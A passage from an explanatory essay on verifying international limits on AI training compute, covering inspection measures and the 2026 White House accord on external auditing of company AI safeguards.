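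The sceptic is therefore right about an agreement signed today that relied on declarations and chip locations. Of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari reviews, the ones a treaty most needs are also the least developed. The sceptic's argument is weaker against a limit backed by resident inspectors, sealed equipment and staff who can safely report violations, because none of these requires a new invention. Together, these measures would probably have a better chance of catching a secret run of 10^26 operations at a known site than one of 10^25, which needs a tenth as many chip-hours and is easier to pass off as ordinary work. They would still be weakest against hidden sites.

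Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit, however good the inspectors are. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot permanently stop an ability from spreading. They think it should be used to oversee the most advanced systems, so that governments understand new abilities and can prepare defences before others catch up. By that standard, a limit that holds for two or three years could still be worth having. Anyone who wants to permanently keep everyone from gaining an ability would have to agree with the sceptic.

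### The auditors that US companies have promised

No verifier currently checks a rule like the invented one. The closest thing in the United States is a promise by companies to let outsiders assess their safeguards. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

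- controls within the company that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The accord also asks companies to make sure their models do not break into technical systems. It does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two auditors could therefore approve two companies on different grounds, and nobody could compare the results. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards, which might reduce this problem.

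Unlike a treaty verifier, the accord's auditor would assess whether a company's safeguards work. The four layers do not limit the size of a training run or require a company to account for its chips. An auditor with good access could still learn things that no outside sensor can detect, such as which model the company tested. This would be relevant to the fourth question, but only for one company at a time and with that company's consent. A rival state would have little reason to rely on the auditor's findings.

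The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as light regulation and reports that the president called it "self-policing". It adds that in June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release. This scheme is closer to the invented rule's prior tests, but developers can decline to take part, and the check happens before release instead of during training.

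On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The task force has since met officials from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.
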